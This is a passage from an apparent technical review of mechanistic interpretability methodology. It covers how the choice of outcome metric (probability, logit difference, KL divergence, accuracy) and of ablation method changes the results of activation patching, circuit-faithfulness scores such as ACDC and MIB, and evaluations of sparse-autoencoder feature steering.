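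They then added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, the last token looked 4.33 times as important as the middle tokens on probability, but only 1.22 times as important on logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens looked more important on logit difference. Both outcomes came from the same patches, so this is an outcome swap. The pattern also held when they patched three or ten layers at a time, and in the larger model GPT-J.

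The shape of the probability curve may explain the gap. Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so the average logit difference was 6.85 in the clean runs and −6.85 in the corrupted ones. Suppose one patch raises it from −6.85 by 3 and another by 6. If only two answers are possible, the probability rises by 0.020 in the first case and by 0.298 in the second, so an effect that is twice as large in logits is 15 times as large in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere, which makes patching plots look too sharp.

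They show this on a single prompt about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last few competitors. The probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. After that, the probability and log-probability level off. A researcher could therefore identify a different layer as decisive depending on the outcome variable.

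How the prompts were corrupted mattered at least as much as the choice of outcome variable. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle layers at the last subject token was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped the subject, whichever outcome variable they used.

### Heads that suppress the answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, labeled by layer and head number, counting from zero. An earlier study of the John-and-Mary task had found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda tried to find the important heads again by patching each one on 500 prompts. They corrupted the prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

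They ran similar tests on two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. In the other, a four-layer model has to predict an argument name in a Python function's docstring. The table lists the heads they detected when they corrupted prompts by replacing words or numbers. A minus sign marks a head that pushes the output away from the clean answer.

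| Task | All three outcomes | Logit difference and KL only | Logit difference only | KL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7 (−) | 11.10 (−) | none | none |
| Years | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 10.7 (−) |
| Python | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5, and 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 at an earlier token | none |

The outcomes mostly agree on which heads have the largest effects. Probability gives the shortest list each time, and every head on that list also appears on at least one other. On the task with years, other researchers had already identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 with more elaborate methods, and the probability list leaves out one of those four.

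The name task shows how measuring probability can miss suppression. In the corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, and a component had to lower this by 0.027, to about 0.003, to be detected. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, or nearly three quarters, and was not detected.

For a single prompt, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers the log-odds by 1.34. The same change in log-odds starting from a probability of 0.5 would lower the probability by 0.29, and the head would have looked very important.

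Two variations support this explanation. When Zhang and Nanda used noise instead of swapping a name, the answer kept a probability of 0.13, and they found both suppressing heads with every outcome variable. When they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could still detect both heads with logit difference but neither with probability.

KL divergence can still miss suppressing heads. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, while leaving the second "John" unchanged, revealed both suppressing heads under logit difference but neither under KL divergence. The paper doesn't explain this result. The cut-off may have contributed, because a few very large effects increase the standard deviation and make smaller ones harder to detect.

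Noise also seems to have produced a misleading result. Under probability and KL divergence, head 0.10 appeared to suppress the answer, although the earlier study had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour, because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy tokens directly. The head's effect on logit difference was also negative, but too small to pass the cut-off.

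Dividing by the starting probability can cause the opposite problem. On arithmetic questions, Zhang and Nanda tried a score from an earlier study that divides the rise in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted-run probability is often tiny, so the score produced an extremely sharp peak. A rise from 0.001 to 0.05 would contribute 49 before averaging, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 would contribute 2.

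### The case for logit difference

When outcomes disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Their main argument comes from how a transformer, the standard kind of language model, produces its output. Each component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes the logits from that total at the end. Apart from a normalisation step, the logit difference is therefore a sum of contributions:

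z(r) − z(r′) = sum over attention heads of (w · a) + sum over MLP layers of (w · m)

Here a is the output of an attention head, m is the output of an MLP layer, and w is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two answers. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts a property of elliptic curves and reports that attention heads account for less than 15 per cent of the total logit variance.

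Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the John-and-Mary task, this component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", no matter what the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how likely "Mary" already was.

Logit difference can also filter out components that are irrelevant to the question. For example, a head might raise the logits of all names because the sentence needs a name next. This raises the probability of "Mary" and lowers the probability of words that aren't names. But if the head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, it doesn't help the model choose between them, and the logit difference doesn't change.

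A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that erases the information behind both answers also raises the logit difference. Suppose a patch in the Eiffel Tower example leaves logits of 2 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 6 for everything else. The logit difference is 0, so this patch scores 0.50, the same as the useful patch in the table. But the probability of "Paris" has barely changed, from 0.017 to 0.018, and the KL effect is 0.1, compared with 3.1 for the useful patch.

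Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately. In this example, the logit of "Paris" stays at 2, so the patch only lowered the logit of "Rome".

However, a component can support the right answer by lowering the others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) gives this as its reason for measuring, on multiple-choice questions, the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of the four options. It also records whether the patch makes the right answer the top choice.

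Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several outcomes routinely. If the outcomes agree, the evidence is stronger than any one of them could provide.

### Why first-order estimates of KL can all be zero

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, which is very slow for large models. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a related method that patches weights instead of activations. Testing the individual neurons of a 13-billion-parameter model exactly took about 20 days of computing, while estimating the results took 28 seconds.

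Such estimates use the gradient of the outcome. If m is the outcome and a is a component's activation, then

effect of changing a to a′ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The tester can compute the gradients for all components together. This works well if the outcome changes roughly in proportion to the activation.

Using gradients to estimate a component's effect fails completely in one common setup, where corrupted activations are inserted into the clean run and the outcome is the KL divergence from the clean run. Before any change, that divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. A smooth curve has zero slope at its minimum, so the estimated effect is zero for every component, however important it is.

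The formula gives the same result. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logit of token k is

p(k) − p_clean(k)

and at the clean run the two probabilities are equal for every token. Take a model with two possible answers and a logit difference of 2, and suppose that corrupting one component lowers it to 1. The true KL divergence is 0.067, but the first-order estimate is 0. For logit difference, the estimate would be the correct −1 if the model responded linearly. In practice, rounding errors might leave tiny non-zero scores, and a tester who ranked components by them would be ranking noise.

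The tester can avoid this problem by starting from the corrupted run, where the output differs from the clean one and the derivative is generally not zero, or by averaging gradients at several points between the two runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) averages over ten such points, although its main outcome is logit difference. Exact patching doesn't have this problem, but exact KL scores taken from the clean run still cannot separate helpful components from suppressing ones.

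Estimating scores instead of computing them exactly can change which components rank highest, even when the gradients are not zero. Sun and colleagues compared exact and estimated scores for the same outcome and found that only about two thirds of the top 20 attention heads were the same. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap ranged from 80 per cent in their smallest model to 49 per cent in their largest.

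### What a component adds and what finally changes

Direct logit attribution and patching can give different results even if both use logit difference, because attribution measures a component's direct effect and patching measures its total effect. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logits. The total effect also includes how later layers respond to the change. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* measures the direct effect by swapping the component's output just before the final normalisation step, so the swap cannot affect any other layer. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

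The two can differ a lot because models sometimes compensate for a disabled component. In the John-and-Mary task, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. If a researcher disables one, backup heads that previously did little take over part of its work. Researchers call this the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the 2023 study that named the effect found that the backup restores about 70% of the lost contribution.

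Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference and head B adds 1.0. A has a backup that restores 1.4 when A is disabled, and B has none. Disabling A therefore lowers the final logit difference by only 0.6, while disabling B lowers it by 1.0. A ranks first by direct contribution, but B ranks first by the effect of disabling it. Switching from logits to probabilities wouldn't resolve this, because with one input and two possible answers, disabling B also causes the larger fall in probability.

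A component can also matter a lot while adding little to the logits directly. "S-inhibition" heads influence which name the name movers attend to. Zhang and Nanda recovered the whole logit difference (a score of 1.04) by restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean output after a name swap. Direct logit attribution doesn't measure a head's effect through other heads.

The better choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. It uses direct logit attribution rather than patching, because inserting clean activations into a head that only detects the contradiction would remove the contradiction, and the head would wrongly appear to have resolved it.

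### Newer comparisons

Zhang and Nanda's models had at most 6 billion parameters, but newer studies give some evidence on larger ones. Sun and colleagues tested which weights make a model follow formatting instructions. They copied one component's weights at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base version and measured how much of the tuned model's behaviour this reproduced.

Their main outcome was an internal score that measured how closely the patched model's activation matched a direction representing the instruction. They also tried KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token distribution. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had to answer in capital letters, the two outcomes gave nearly the same top 20 heads and top 200 neurons.

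This is good evidence that changing the outcome can leave the list of components almost intact. However, it comes from one model and one task, and Sun and colleagues show the overlap in charts without giving a percentage. They also don't test logit difference or the probability of a particular answer, so we can't tell whether probability still hides suppressing components. We might expect the two outcomes to agree here, since both measure a return to the same tuned model and the direction was chosen because it restores the behaviour.

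Changing the intervention made much more difference. When Sun and colleagues patched activations instead of weights and kept the internal score, the two methods' top components had only limited overlap. Activation patching mostly identified heads and neurons in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues interpret the early neurons as the source of the instruction signal and the middle heads as the parts that gather it and pass it on.

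An internal score doesn't always agree with KL as closely as it did in Sun and colleagues' comparison. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) combines layers from a smaller and a larger model to build models of intermediate size. Choosing the layers by KL divergence produced much better models than choosing them by the similarity of the two models' last-layer activations. Choosing by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text, worked nearly as well as KL. The goal was better performance rather than explanation, but the result is a reason to check an internal score against the model's output before ranking components by that score.

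## Does a circuit that passes on one outcome pass on another?

A circuit that passes on one outcome does not always pass on another. For example, a circuit that leaves out suppressing components can pass easily on logit difference but do badly on KL divergence. KL divergence and accuracy can also give conflicting results when the full model is unsure of its answer. However, published scores have changed at least as much with how researchers isolate the circuit as with which outcome they measure.

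### How researchers score a circuit

To score a circuit, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and ablates everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations so that they no longer carry information specific to the prompt. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their average over many prompts, and resample ablation with values saved from another prompt. The researcher then compares the output with the full model's. For the John-and-Mary task, the usual score is

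recovered logit difference = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

Others report the KL divergence from the full model, or the share of prompts that the circuit answers correctly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) calls KL unsuitable for comparing results across tasks because it has no upper limit, and adds a divergence that runs from 0 to 1.

### Recovering more than 100 per cent

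Suppose some heads add 4.0 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" and suppressing heads subtract 2.5, so the full model's logit difference is 1.5. The table compares three circuits when "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers.

| What the circuit keeps | Logit difference | Recovered | Probability of "Mary" | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 1.5 | 100% | 0.818 | 0 |
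| Only the supporting heads | 4.0 | 267% | 0.982 | 0.273 |
| Most of both kinds (3.0 − 2.0) | 1.0 | 67% | 0.731 | 0.021 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.218 |

The circuit with only supporting heads gives the right answer and recovers far more than 100 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But by KL divergence it is further from the full model than an empty circuit is. The circuit that keeps most heads of both kinds recovers only 67 per cent of the logit difference, but its probabilities are much closer to the full model's.

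*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that recovered 348 per cent, and suggests that the circuit was probably missing many important features with negative effects.

A ratio of probabilities can also exceed 100 per cent, but by a limited amount, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) divide the probability that a circuit gives the right token by the full model's. In their main example, a small model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next token after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit could score at most 1/0.98, or about 102 per cent, on this example, even if it left out every component that suppresses "eat".

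The published circuit for the John-and-Mary task scores very differently on different outcomes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports a logit difference of 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for GPT-2 small, a recovery of 79 per cent. The KL divergence between their outputs was 0.44. If the two names were the only possible answers and every prompt had these average logit differences, the KL divergence would be 0.008, so nearly all of the 0.44 must come from other words or from variation between prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly different version of the circuit and found that it gave the same answer as the full model 99 per cent of the time.

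### The published 87 per cent

The paper that introduced this circuit reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept logit difference as the outcome and varied the rest of the test.

The original test ablated nodes (whole attention heads) outside the circuit, which left in place every connection between the circuit's own heads, including connections that the circuit does not contain. When Miller and colleagues ablated these connections, or edges, too, the recovered logit difference rose substantially. When they also respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent. The extra connections must, on balance, have been reducing the logit difference. This result is worrying for the published circuit because the edge test matches the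 circuit's description most closely.

Changing from mean to resample ablation lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered them. In another case study, about which sport a famous player plays, the type of ablation had a large effect. The resampled activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer and the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, which is about 33 per cent with three sports.

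Averaging was another source of variation. The original researchers divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Miller and colleagues also computed the percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores. The two methods can even choose different circuits, as in this invented example:

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
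| Logit difference, prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 (90%) | 3.0 (60%) |
| Logit difference, prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 (20%) | 0.5 (100%) |
| Ratio of averages | | 84% | 64% |
| Average of ratios | | 55% | 80% |

The ratio of averages favours A because prompt 1 supplies most of the total, while the average of ratios favours B because it weights both prompts equally. Near-zero denominators can also inflate an average of ratios, and Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. KL divergence avoids this problem because it needs no division.

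Their results also varied widely between ordinary prompts. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well.

### Searching with KL or with logit difference

Automatic methods for finding circuits need an outcome to search with as well as one to test with. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It ablates each edge in turn and permanently removes the edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold.

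They compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. They ran all three first with KL and then with each task's own measure, which was logit difference for the names and Python tasks and probability difference for the years task. The table shows how well the results matched circuits found by hand, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance.

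| Task | ACDC, KL | SP, KL | HISP, KL | ACDC, task measure | SP, task measure | HISP, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Years | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Python | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With KL, ACDC came first on every task. With the task's own measure, it fell to last on two of them.

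Suppressing heads explain part of this. Removing one raises the logit difference, so keeping it doesn't help a search that maximises logit difference. With that metric, ACDC did not find the suppressing heads of the names task at any threshold. With KL divergence it found them, but only at thresholds so low that it also kept many heads the original study had not identified. Some searches for high logit difference produced small circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

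Conmy and colleagues also tried to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising the circuit's, but the search became unstable. Once a partial circuit's logit difference exceeds the full model's, removing a useful component brings the two closer, so ACDC discards components it would otherwise keep.

This experiment changed the outcome that guided the search but kept the test fixed, so it was not an outcome swap. The test is also debatable, since ACDC's score on the names task fell from 0.869 to 0.539 when zero ablation replaced resampling, even though the search still used KL. Miller and colleagues showed that, on two tiny models with known programs, all three methods could recover the circuit perfectly when the search and the reference circuit were based on the same kind of ablation.

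For the Python task, Conmy and colleagues scored five finished circuits on both KL divergence and logit difference, and the circuits ranked in the same order on both. The best circuit had a KL divergence of 0.33 and a logit difference of 0.58, slightly above the full model's 0.48. The worst had a KL divergence of 1.2 and a logit difference of −1.7.

### MIB's two scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with a track for methods that find circuits. (MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.) Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's edges. For each circuit C, they compute

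f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They then summarise the curve of f against circuit size in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better, even above 1.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best.

A method whose circuits all had f = 1.5 would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. A method whose circuits all had f = 0.9 would have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, so it would rank below the first method on CPR but above it on CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help the model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

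The table gives some of their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and NAP does the same for individual neurons. The IG versions average the gradients over several points. Information flow routes keep an edge if its source and destination have similar activations.

| Method | Names, CPR | Names, CMD | Multiple choice, CPR | Multiple choice, CMD |
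|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 2.08 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.60 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| NAP-IG | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

On the names task, CPR and CMD rank the methods similarly. On multiple-choice questions, the neuron methods have the highest CPR but do worse than all three EAP methods on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both scores across all tasks and models.

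The reversal on multiple choice arises partly because Mueller and colleagues built separate circuits for the two scores. For CPR they took the edges with the highest edge scores, which leaves out suppressing edges, and for CMD they took the edges with the largest edge scores regardless of sign. A single set of circuits could not have produced both NAP-IG's CPR of 1.87 and its CMD of 0.33, because CMD must be at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, which here is 0.87.Ildiko-free selection differences also explain how EAP-IG-inputs could produce some circuits for the names task that averaged about twice the full model's logit difference and others that matched it almost exactly.

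*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can get a worse CMD by correctly identifying suppressing components. Suppose four edges each add 1 to the logit difference and a fifth subtracts 2.5, for a total of 1.5. The suppressing edge has the largest magnitude, so it is added to the circuit first, giving f = −2.5/1.5 ≈ −1.67. The penalty shrinks as the supporting edges are added, but it still counts against the method at small circuit sizes.

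A method's developers can choose which score to report. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD scores for its method, RelP, which ranked first on three Llama tasks and second on the other two. Given how differently the neuron methods did on multiple choice, these rankings are weak evidence of how RelP would rank on CPR.

Both scores use logit difference, so MIB doesn't directly test whether KL would rank the methods differently. One of its methods, Uniform Gradient Sampling, trains its circuits to keep KL low. On the names task with GPT-2, it had a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, so on that task the circuits trained for low KL also closely matched the full model's logit difference. They matched less closely on multiple choice with a small Qwen model, where the CPR was 1.17 and the CMD was 0.20.

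### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC with KL divergence to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence of words earlier in the prompt. The researchers found circuits for rare and common words separately. These circuits contained different edges but worked almost equally well on each other's words.

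The KL figures below are for one circuit per model, and the accuracies are averages over fifteen.

| Model | KL from full model | Circuits' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The smallest model has the best KL but by far the worst accuracy. This is mostly because the full 70M model is bad at the task, with accuracy between 30 and 67 per cent depending on the words, so a circuit that copies it closely makes many of the same mistakes. The four larger models all reach at least 92.9 per cent accuracy.

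KL and top-1 accuracy should also agree better for models that are confident in their answers. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95, any KL divergence below 0.49 leaves that answer above one half, so it stays on top. But if the three leading options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a change to 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25 flips the top answer with a KL divergence of only 0.004.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also record the right token's probability and whether that token is among the top five or ten. A token with a probability above 1/6 must be in the top five, because otherwise at least five other tokens would be at least as probable and the probabilities would sum to more than 1. For the top ten, the threshold is 1/11. A circuit that gives the right token a high probability therefore cannot fail on top-10 accuracy, but a circuit can pass on top-10 accuracy while getting nearly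 every answer wrong.

The gap between probability and accuracy is largest for the edges shared by all five groups of circuits for a model. In Pythia-1.4B, this shared core gave the right token 72 per cent of the probability that the full circuits gave it, but had only 14 per cent of their accuracy. A small loss of probability can make many answers wrong if another token is almost as probable. But the two figures are comparable only if both tests kept the same connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, rather than only the selected edges, accuracy rose by between 0.22 and 0.85, depending on the model.

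Ablating more connections lowered the score here but raised it in Miller and colleagues' test. The choice of outcome may explain the difference, because removing suppressing connections can push logit difference far above the full model's, while accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

EAP-IG, the method that led MIB, did poorly in this study. With as many edges as ACDC's circuits, its circuits had an accuracy of only 0.02 to 0.15 on the four larger models. MIB measures whether a circuit scores one answer above another, while top-1 accuracy requires the right token to score above every other token in the vocabulary, which is harder. The task and the models also differed, so the difference in outcome variable may not explain the poor result.

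### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took pairs of circuits with the same number of edges and scored both by KL on 100 prompts. They then used 100 other prompts to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models, the circuit with the better KL score agreed with the full model less often in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. They also found such reversals with logit difference and a difference in probability, which they computed from the same runs.

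Some reversals would occur by chance, because the prompts were different and one percentage point of agreement is about one prompt in a hundred. When Geng and colleagues randomly swapped edges in published circuits to make new ones, following KL lowered agreement by an average of only 1.2 to 4.0 points on the language-model tasks. But in 333 of those reversals, agreement fell by at least 5 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

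They treat agreement as the better guide to whether a circuit has captured the model's behaviour. But agreement depends only on the top answer, so it can miss other differences. In the invented example with "Mary" and "John", both non-empty circuits agree perfectly with the full model, including the one that recovers 267 per cent.

Changing the ablation could matter far more. On the years task, KL ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. Geng and colleagues argue that ablation gives the circuit's components unfamiliar inputs, so KL partly measures how well a circuit works on such inputs. They selected 100 pairs in which the wrong ranking persisted and restored some of the full model's original signals. KL then ranked the better circuit higher in 96 of them.

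## Do a feature's effects on token scores predict what the model writes?

A feature's effects on token scores usually predict what the model writes better than the inputs that activate the feature do, but they don't always predict it well. Steering a feature can make a word far more likely but ruin the text, or shift many probabilities without changing the top answer. Methods for finding features also rank differently on different tests, although most published comparisons change the task as well as the outcome variable.

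### How researchers find and test features

An activation is a long list of numbers, and a feature's direction is a list of the same length. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, and subtract the averages:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Another way is to train a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two groups, and use the direction it learns. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labelled texts. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

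a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets weak entries to zero, and training keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each entry of the vector a is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. A language model usually writes the feature's label from the texts that activate the feature most.

The tester ablates a feature by setting its entry to zero, and steers with it by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, giving x + αw.

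A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Suppose the first number in an activation is the strength of a concept plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. A probe can detect the concept perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0), because the noise averages out. This direction is a worse detector, but adding it to an activation changes only the first number. Adding the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which later layers may use for something else.

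### Four outcomes

SAE researchers often measure reconstruction error or next-token loss, −ln p(correct token), averaged over ordinary text. These averages cover everything the model does, so a rare feature barely affects them. If ablating a feature raises the loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0002.

The other three outcomes are more specific: the logit or probability of chosen tokens, whether the top-ranked token changes, and the rating another language model (the judge) gives a longer text.

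Small effects on token probabilities can add up over a long text. Suppose steering raises the probability of a wedding-related word from 0.001 to 0.02 at each of 100 positions, regardless of the preceding text. If the model samples each word from its predicted probabilities, the chance of at least one such word rises from about 10 to 87 per cent. If it always writes the most probable token, the text may not change.

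### Features that respond and features that produce

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that produce it. For each of several thousand SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, they projected the feature's direction onto the vocabulary and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

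For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly strengthened the feature. They took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's output and computed

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is how much steering raises P. Rank hardly affects it, because a token in 1,000th place can have a probability of at most 0.001. The score is therefore almost the same as the rise in probability of a listed token.

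Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. One feature in layer 8 responded to forms of "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but stronger steering produced only "hair" repeated. The stronger setting could easily score better on a test that measured only the probability of "hair".

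Arad and colleagues then had the steered models write up to 20 tokens after each of 50 prompts, and counted the tokens that were on the feature's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not change the average significantly. The output score and the count use the same list, so this result mainly shows that a feature's effect on the next token persists as the model keeps writing.

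Bad steering can also raise the count. One feature's top token was "contact", but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses". That word was further down the list, so the repetition counted as a success.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent test, a benchmark in which a language model scores the steered text from 0 to 2. Using all features, Arad and colleagues measured average scores of 0.293 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and 0.387 in layer 31. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the averages to 0.546 and 0.470.

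These gains of 86 and 21 per cent are smaller than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper's abstract, whose baseline is the lower SAE scores originally reported for AxBench. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the threshold. Still, the result is good evidence that a feature's effect on one token after one prompt helps predict how the generated text is judged. But a higher threshold didn't always raise the average. In layer 20, the average fell from 0.373 to 0.338 when the threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

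### Describing features by what they do

Labels based on activating texts may describe what activates a feature but miss its effect on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with two alternatives. One uses the tokens that score highest when the feature's direction is projected onto the vocabulary, as above. The other strengthens the feature on random prompts and uses the tokens whose logits change most. In each case, a language model writes a description from the evidence.

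They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered with the feature and with two random ones, producing 12 short texts per feature. A judge then read the description and picked the set of texts that matched it, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

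Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions based on output tokens generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three sources usually did best on both tests. So a feature's effects on logits provide information about the text it produces that its activating inputs don't.

The best success rates on the output test were about 66 per cent for residual-stream features and 45 to 50 per cent for MLP features. If the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses at random, it recognised them about half the time for residual-stream features and only about a fifth to a quarter of the time for MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy.

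The steering strengths were set so that each feature caused the same KL divergence in the next-token predictions. Otherwise, a feature might have been easier to recognise simply because it was steered more strongly. But equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal damage to the text, because one feature might replace a word with a synonym while another breaks the grammar.

They also examined "dead" features, which never activate on a reference collection of texts. Ablating such a feature on those texts would have no effect on any outcome, because its value is already zero. Using the output tokens as clues, they wrote prompts that activated 62 per cent of the dead residual-stream features they tried and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. An ablation may therefore show no effect only because the tester used texts that don't activate the feature.

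### Likelihoods and open-ended answers

Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions because the probability of each option is easy to read off. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example where this misleads. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its programming, using a direction computed from pairs of contrasting answers. When they asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone and gave it two options, it chose to agree, but without the options it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

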